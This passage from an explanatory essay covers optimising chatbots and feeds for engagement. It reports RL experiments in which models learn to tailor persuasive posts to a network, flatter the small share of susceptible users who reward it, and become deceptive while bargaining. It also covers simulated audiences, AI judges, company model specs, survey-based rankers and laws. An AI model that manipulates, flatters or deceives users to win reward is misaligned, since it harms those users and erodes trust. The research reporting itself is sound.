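|post's score − user's opinion| ≤ 0.2

The user's followers then see the post and apply the same rule, and so on until nobody new engages. The reward combines the post's reach with a readability score:

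reward = √(readability × number of users who engaged)

The researchers used this reward to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Under these rules, the best post depends on which users pass it along, and it need not match the opinion of most of the audience. Suppose a post can reach a crowd of fifty users only by passing from Ann to Bob and then to the crowd. Ann's opinion is 0.5, Bob's is 0.7 and everyone in the crowd is at 0.8. A post with a score of 0.8 matches the crowd's opinion, but Ann ignores it, so it never reaches them. A post at 0.65 is within 0.2 of everyone's opinion, so it reaches all fifty. If posts start with Bob instead, one at 0.8 works just as well.

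In the experiments, Gemma learned to tailor its posts to its network. When it completed the sentence "Cats are the most" for a network of users who disliked cats, its usual cheerful tone became negative. It generally learned faster when it posted from a central position. It failed to learn a good strategy in the time allowed when it posted from the smallest community in a loosely connected network with varied opinions.

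The researchers then used networks of real Twitter users from the debates on Brexit and on Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum. They trained separate models for the two largest opposing camps in each debate, because training on the whole Brexit network had favoured one side. In examples from the full Brexit network, a generated post for leaving the European Union reached 2,799 users in simulation, compared with 2,700 for a real tweet from the same account. A generated post for remaining reached 2,422, compared with 3,739 for the real tweet.

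These numbers are weak evidence of how well the posts were written. Once a post has its score, the simulation no longer uses its text, so a joke, a lie and a careful argument with the same score spread equally far from the same account. In the Italian example, the real and the generated posts for "No" both reached 2,233 people. The score is also only a rough guide to political opinion, because it comes from a model that detects positive or negative feeling. For example, a furious attack on the European Union supports leaving it but sounds negative.

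The readability formula is also a weak safeguard. It estimates the school grade needed to understand a text, so harder texts score higher. The reward doesn't measure accuracy, and a post at grade 16 that reaches 225 people earns the same reward as one at grade 9 that reaches 400.

Coppolillo and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with actual retweets for the most popular Brexit tweets. A line fitted to the data explained 86% of the variation in retweets, but the fitting method excludes points that don't fit, so that figure overstates how well the predictions matched. On that line, 1,000 more simulated users corresponded to only about 40 more retweets. The simulation may rank popular tweets reasonably well, but it greatly exaggerates how far they spread. The comparison covered only tweets that people wrote, and nobody posted the generated ones.

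### How closely simulated people match real ones

Williams and colleagues have a strong reply to doubts about their simulated users. Their model learned to identify susceptible people even when they made up only 2% of the total, so the simulation only has to be realistic for a small minority. It is plausible that such people exist, since people in the earlier sycophancy studies rated endorsement of their own conduct above criticism. But the reply doesn't apply to experiments that depend on an audience's average reaction, such as El and Zou's.

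Language models asked to act as readers can be poor predictors of real clicks. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) asked a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters which of two headlines from Upworthy's tests it would click as a reader. It picked the real winner in 53.7% of 2,892 pairs, barely better than chance. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model, reached 72.1%. After training on real clicks from earlier tests, the same Qwen model reached 86.5%. All the pairs had clear winners, so these figures would be lower for closer contests.

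When asked to answer as a reader, Qwen tended to make the mistake of choosing headlines with question marks, which real readers clicked less often. A writing model trained against such an audience would learn to write headlines as questions, and would get fewer real clicks even as its simulated success rose. Using several invented readers didn't help much. A panel of eight personas played by Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 71.0% of the time on a smaller set of pairs, about the same as Opus 5.5 answering once without personas.

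Simulated readers can be more accurate when given real information about a person. On a set of news recommendations, a model given a reader's past clicks predicted the next click about as well as one trained on clicks. Predicting how long people would watch a video was hard for every model, including those trained on real behaviour.

Simulated customers also tend to be too interested. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 real conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales chatbot and its customers. Chen stopped each conversation at several points, had a language model write the customer's next message, and compared it with the real one. The simulated messages were close to the real ones for customers who later paid. For those who didn't, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real messages, and the simulated customers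 spent nearly twice as much time weighing up the offer as the real customers did.

Telling the model that it could lose interest did not fix this, because it then simulated the real buyers as too reluctant. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers were considering the purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Chen warns that a sales chatbot trained on such customers would learn that pressure works better than it does. El and Zou's shoppers were even more cooperative because they had to buy something.

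Using more models is only a partial remedy. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models, including GPT-4o-mini, answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. The models' estimates of the share of people choosing each answer were off by about 20 percentage points on average, and 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six. Averaging the estimates of any number of similar models would therefore reduce the typical error by only about a quarter. El and Zou's twenty voters were all simulated by one model, so a large majority among them is weak evidence that real people would agree.

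An error matters less in a comparison when it affects both sides equally. If a model overestimates support for a policy by the same amount in France and Germany, its estimate of the difference between the two countries may still be right. Similarly, a simulated audience that overrates every sales pitch equally can still pick the better one. But if the audience overrates pitches that contain question marks, it may pick the worse one because it has more of them.

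Human data can partly correct the problem. Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to adjust the estimates for the other five, which cut the average error from 19 points to 13. *HumanLM* (2026) trains simulators to work out a person's beliefs and emotions before writing a response, instead of only copying the person's style. This improved agreement with real responses by 16% over the best alternative, but the judge was another language model.

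### AI judges and small models

Language models also measured most of the harm in these experiments. El and Zou checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on 100 texts, twenty for each kind of harm. The labels were mostly right, but GPT-4o missed four of the ten texts that a person had judged to encourage unsafe behaviour. Ten harmless texts for each kind of harm are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would add ten flags per thousand texts, a lot compared with the 17 per thousand flagged among Qwen's original posts. But false alarms would not explain the rise to 48 per thousand after training unless training changed the posts in a way that made GPT-4o mislabel more of them.

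Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to filter the training data and to measure much of the harm that remained, so the measurement could miss the same harms as the filter. The model also seems to have undercounted harm, since it often failed to flag responses that encouraged gullible users to overeat or overspend when its prompt didn't say they were gullible.

All the models the researchers trained are small by the standards of late 2026. The therapy, booking, advice and politics results also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so they are not specific to Llama. El and Zou also trained GPT-4o-mini and raised its win rate in sales by up to 8 points, but reported no harm figures for it. OpenAI's system blocked them from training it on campaign statements but allowed sales pitches and social media posts.

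In a related experiment on bargaining rather than audiences, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to get the best deal for itself. The model became more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and a penalty kept it close to the original model. This supports El and Zou's general claim on a different task, but it does not replicate their experiment or show what would happen with a much larger model.

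The public quickly noticed the flattery in ChatGPT's April 2025 update because it affected nearly everyone. A chatbot that flattered only the 2% of users who rewarded it most would draw far fewer complaints, because few people would see the flattery and those who did would like it.

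## Targets proposed in place of engagement

A company that gives up engagement as a target needs another one, because reinforcement learning and A/B tests both require a metric to increase. AI developers have mostly responded by writing down how they want their models to behave. Some social media companies have instead trained their ranking models on users' answers to survey questions.

### Written aims at OpenAI and Anthropic

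Three months after withdrawing its flattering version of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But it also said that it tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that they found ChatGPT useful enough to keep using.

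It is much easier to count return visits than to know whether people did what they came for. OpenAI said only that it was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. Staff choosing between two versions of a model may well rely on the count of return visits.

On the same day, OpenAI began interrupting long sessions to ask whether it was a good time for a break. The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". These interruptions may shorten some sessions, but they don't change the replies that made them long.

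OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, covers the models' replies. Under the rule "No other objectives", the model must not pursue revenue or try to sell upgrades for their own sake. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about a paid plan, and the correct reply explains that the free plan may be enough.

This rule restricts only the model's goals, so OpenAI could follow it and still release whichever candidate version brought people back most often. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI goes further and commits to optimizing replies for users' benefit rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" gives the company a lot of discretion, since it decides which time is beneficial.

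The October 2025 revision also added a section called "Respect real-world ties". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, described it as a way to avoid patterns that encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is "root-level", so neither users nor developers can override it.

OpenAI measures this aim to some extent. It announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it had added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update that month, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. OpenAI could use such tests to block the release of a model that encourages dependence, but they measure how well replies match experts' idea of a good reply,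 not what happens to users.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, human agency, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage that criticizes models for optimizing for "immediate approval", but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

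Anthropic addresses engagement more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

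A developer can't compute a reward from the comparison with a friend, and the most readily available data may contradict it. Anthropic's researchers found that conversations which risked distorting users' judgement got more thumbs-up than average, so training on thumbs-up would work against the constitution. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes separate work to reduce sycophancy, which gives part of the aim a test that doesn't depend on users' approval.

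Pursuing these aims can also reduce usage. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's efforts to make ChatGPT less sycophantic after GPT-4o had reduced engagement.

### How advertising changes the incentive

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI argued that its goals match those of its users, because people whom ChatGPT really helps will want to subscribe for the long term. That argument is weaker for nonpaying users who see advertisements, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026.

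Charging a flat subscription instead of relying on advertising weakens a company's incentive to get people to send its chatbot more messages. Suppose, with invented figures, that each message costs the company 2 cents to answer. A subscriber who pays $20 a month leaves a margin of $14 after sending 300 messages that month, but only $8 after sending 600. If a free user's messages each bring in 3 cents of advertising, the margin rises from $3 at 300 messages to $6 at 600. Subscriptions don't remove the incentive entirely, because heavier users are probably more likely to renew.

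Most of the public argument has been about whether advertisers will influence a chatbot's answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users have no access to the training process and so can't check whether OpenAI has tuned replies to favour a product. It also questions whether advertisers will settle for a labelled box beside the answer. In an interview reported by MediaPost, Fidji Simo, as OpenAI's head of applications, argued instead that a chatbot that discusses products frankly will push advertisers to fix those products, which will "reinforce neutrality".

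Even if Simo is right, a company that keeps advertisers from influencing its chatbot's answers could still earn more if the chatbot ended each answer with a tempting question. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was keeping Claude free of advertising partly because ads would create an incentive to optimize for time spent and return visits.

### Rankers trained on survey answers

*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the most detailed recent attempt to rank content by what people say about it, which Meta made for Reels, Facebook's feed of short videos. Every day, Meta asks thousands of people in randomly chosen viewing sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It then converts each rating to a yes or a no.

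A small model then learns to predict the answer from the main ranker's existing predictions about the user and the video. Those predictions exist for everybody, so the small model can estimate an answer even for someone who has never seen the survey. Meta gives videos with a high estimate a modest boost in the ranking and demotes those with a low one.

The table compares this model with the rules Meta had used before to infer people's interests.

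| Measure | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos counted as a match. Guessing "no match" every time would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules were.

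In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.8%. Total engagement with this feed also rose, by 5.2%. Meta says that retention improved but gives no figure.

The question is narrow, however, because someone trying to stop gambling could truthfully answer that a video about betting matches their interests perfectly. A better question is whether people want to see more of the same. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, quoted by Social Media Today, argues that people can't look away from a car crash but, if asked afterwards, don't want to see another.

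Other companies have tried questions closer to that. In 2019 Facebook began asking people which posts were worth their time. YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts their watch time as "valued" only if they give four or five. Like Meta, it trains a model to predict the answers people haven't given. In a Lawfare essay, writers including some who work on Instagram's policies argue that survey answers are already among the signals rankers use, so critics exaggerate how much rankers depend on engagement. But a survey answer can be one signal among dozens and carry hardly any weight, so its presence in a formula is weak evidence that the ranker depends less on engagement.

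### Who answers, and which number wins

Few people answer surveys, but a large platform can still collect enough responses to use. If a million people see a question and 1% respond, the company has 10,000 answers, enough to train a small correction to an existing ranker. The harder problem is that people who answer may differ from those who don't.

Suppose a survey reaches 5,000 people who liked a video and 5,000 who didn't. If 2% of the first group answer and 4% of the second, the company gets 100 favourable answers and 200 unfavourable ones, and concludes that a third of viewers liked the video when half did. Meta gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. This corrects the result if, say, young people answer less often than old people, but not if annoyed viewers answer more often than contented ones of the same age and habits, because the company doesn't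 know which non-respondents were annoyed.

A company may also weaken a survey-based target when optimizing for it reduces usage. In November 2020 the New York Times reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and had trained a model to predict and demote posts they would consider bad. The model worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

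On Reels, too, Meta presents the survey partly as a way to increase retention. Such improvements are real, but they tend to reach users only where more satisfied users also return more often.

### Rewards that wait for the outcome

A developer could wait and reward good outcomes instead of asking for a verdict, but a single late outcome must then serve as the label for many earlier replies. If a user receives 200 replies in a month, whether they are active on day 30 provides only one label for all 200, whereas a continuation label is available for nearly every reply.

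The effect of one reply on such an outcome is also tiny. A common rule of thumb for A/B tests gives the number of people needed in each group as

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the usual rate and d is the change to detect. If 30% of people normally return, detecting a rise of one percentage point takes about 34,000 people per group. Detecting a tenth of a point takes 3.4 million. A company with hundreds of millions of users can compare two whole versions of a chatbot this way, but it can't run such a test for every reply it wants to score.

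Companies therefore look for something they can measure now that predicts later outcomes. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) proposes asking people whether they intend to come back for similar content. Their answers predicted next-day retention better than engagement or other survey questions did, especially for people with little history on the platform. In A/B tests, a ranker that used a model of these answers raised engagement and retention and showed people less low-quality content. The paper's subtitle refers to "long-term user value", but next-day retention is a short-term measure, and a two-week test can't show whether people were glad of the change a year later.

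For chatbots, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to show the evaluator a simulated outcome before they judge the reply. In their main setting, a chatbot advises a customer on what to buy. If customers rate the advice immediately, the chatbot can score well by glossing over a missing feature, but customers who rate it after discovering the omission rate it lower. Training on the later ratings made the advice more useful. The method avoids waiting for real outcomes, but it depends on a realistic simulation, and it is far easier to simulate the result of a product choice, such as whether a television has the right socket, than the result of a personal decision, such as leaving a husband.

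Retention has a deeper flaw as a long-term reward, which no amount of data will fix. A student who uses a chatbot every day because it helps with harder and harder projects may have similar usage logs to an office worker who uses it every day because they no longer trust themselves to write an email.

One way to distinguish usefulness from dependence is to offer people a limit on their use and see whether they want it. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song did this with about 2,000 American smartphone users in a study published in 2022. Participants given the option to set daily limits on their future use cut their screen time by about 16% over twelve weeks. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. A chatbot developer would learn much more from a similar test than from the return rate.

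### What the law reaches

Legislators have mostly regulated what surrounds the model or the ranker. The table sets out the main rules and cases.

| Measure | What it requires | Status | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Notice that a companion chatbot is AI, a protocol for suicidal users, and break reminders every three hours for known minors | Took effect in January 2026 | Mainly product features |
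| New York's companion law | A protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Took effect in November 2025 | Mainly product features |
| California's SB 976 | A parent's consent before a minor gets a feed selected using data about them | Federal appeals court declined to block the feed rules in September 2025 | The ranker's inputs |
| EU Digital Services Act, choice of feed | A feed without profiling on very large platforms | Dutch court ordered Meta to make users' choice last, October 2025 | The ranker's inputs, for those who choose it |
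| EU Digital Services Act, duty to reduce risks | Assessment and reduction of risks from a platform's design, including its recommender | Preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 | Potentially the ranker's target |

An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. A company that trained its chatbot to prolong conversations would have had trouble complying, but legislators removed the clause. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably put engagement above safety or validation above facts. Newsom feared that such broad restrictions would amount to banning children from using companion chatbots at all.

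The break reminders in SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, resemble a feature ChatGPT already had, and the law did not require OpenAI to change what it rewards in training. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* treats reminders as one of the product safeguards that accompany OpenAI's rules for the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that in August 2026 the company also clarified its rules on how the model should relate to teenagers.

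Under SB 976, a platform can't use a child's recorded behaviour to select posts unless a parent agrees. This requirement affects ranking more than a reminder does, but it restricts only the data, not the ranker's goal. A platform would need the same consent whether it used the data to find videos worth the child's time or to keep the child scrolling.

The European Commission's case against TikTok comes closest to addressing what a recommender optimizes for. In preliminary findings, the Commission objected to TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommender, and suggested that TikTok would have to adapt the recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. Preliminary findings don't compel any change, but a final decision can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

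American courts have left room for rules on what platforms optimize. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects platforms' editorial choices, but it expressly declined to address feeds that respond solely to how users behave. A ranker that only predicts engagement may therefore have weaker protection than one that applies a standard of quality. Juries can also award damages over a platform's design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their platforms heavily since childhood. Damages make compulsive use more expensive for a company but don't specify what it should optimize instead.

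### The charge of paternalism

Critics of all these targets ask who decides what people would want on reflection. If a panel of psychiatrists or an AI company's policy team decides, the company has replaced users' choices with the taste of educated professionals. A study by Stray and colleagues supports this worry. Experts picked the five alternative rankers it tested, and users found their feeds slightly worse.

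OpenAI takes the objection seriously. Its 2025 Spec made as many rules as possible easy to override, to "avoid being paternalistic". The 2026 revision, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can mention this and help them think, but it must not treat its guess about their later judgement as a decision they have already made.

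That works well in conversation, where the user can respond. It is harder to apply in training, because a reward model has to score the reply that mentions regret against the one that only polishes the email, and someone has to choose the labels. It is also hard to apply in ranking, because there is no chance to discuss a video with the viewer before showing it.

Defenders of reflective targets reply that someone still decides what to value when a platform ranks by engagement, since staff at X and Facebook chose the weights in their ranking formulas and users never voted on them. Ranking by engagement also favours people's impulses over their considered preferences. The defenders are right that no target is neutral, but this doesn't show that experts would choose a better one.

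The stronger reply is to let users make the reflective judgement themselves. The limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues were optional. Similarly, a chatbot could ask new users whether they would rather have answers or be taught, and ask again after a month. This meets most of the objection, though people may give respectable answers that they don't mean, and what they endorse may change between Sunday evening and Friday night. Companies most want to use this method on the great majority of users, who never express a view, but it fails for them because a model has to predict their reflective judgements from other people's.

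In *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues argue that Anthropic leaves its ethical terms undefined and should anchor them in human rights law, which governments have agreed on and no company wrote. Such law could help rule out deception or discrimination by a chatbot, but it offers little help to a ranker choosing between two harmless videos, even if the viewer will soon forget one of them.
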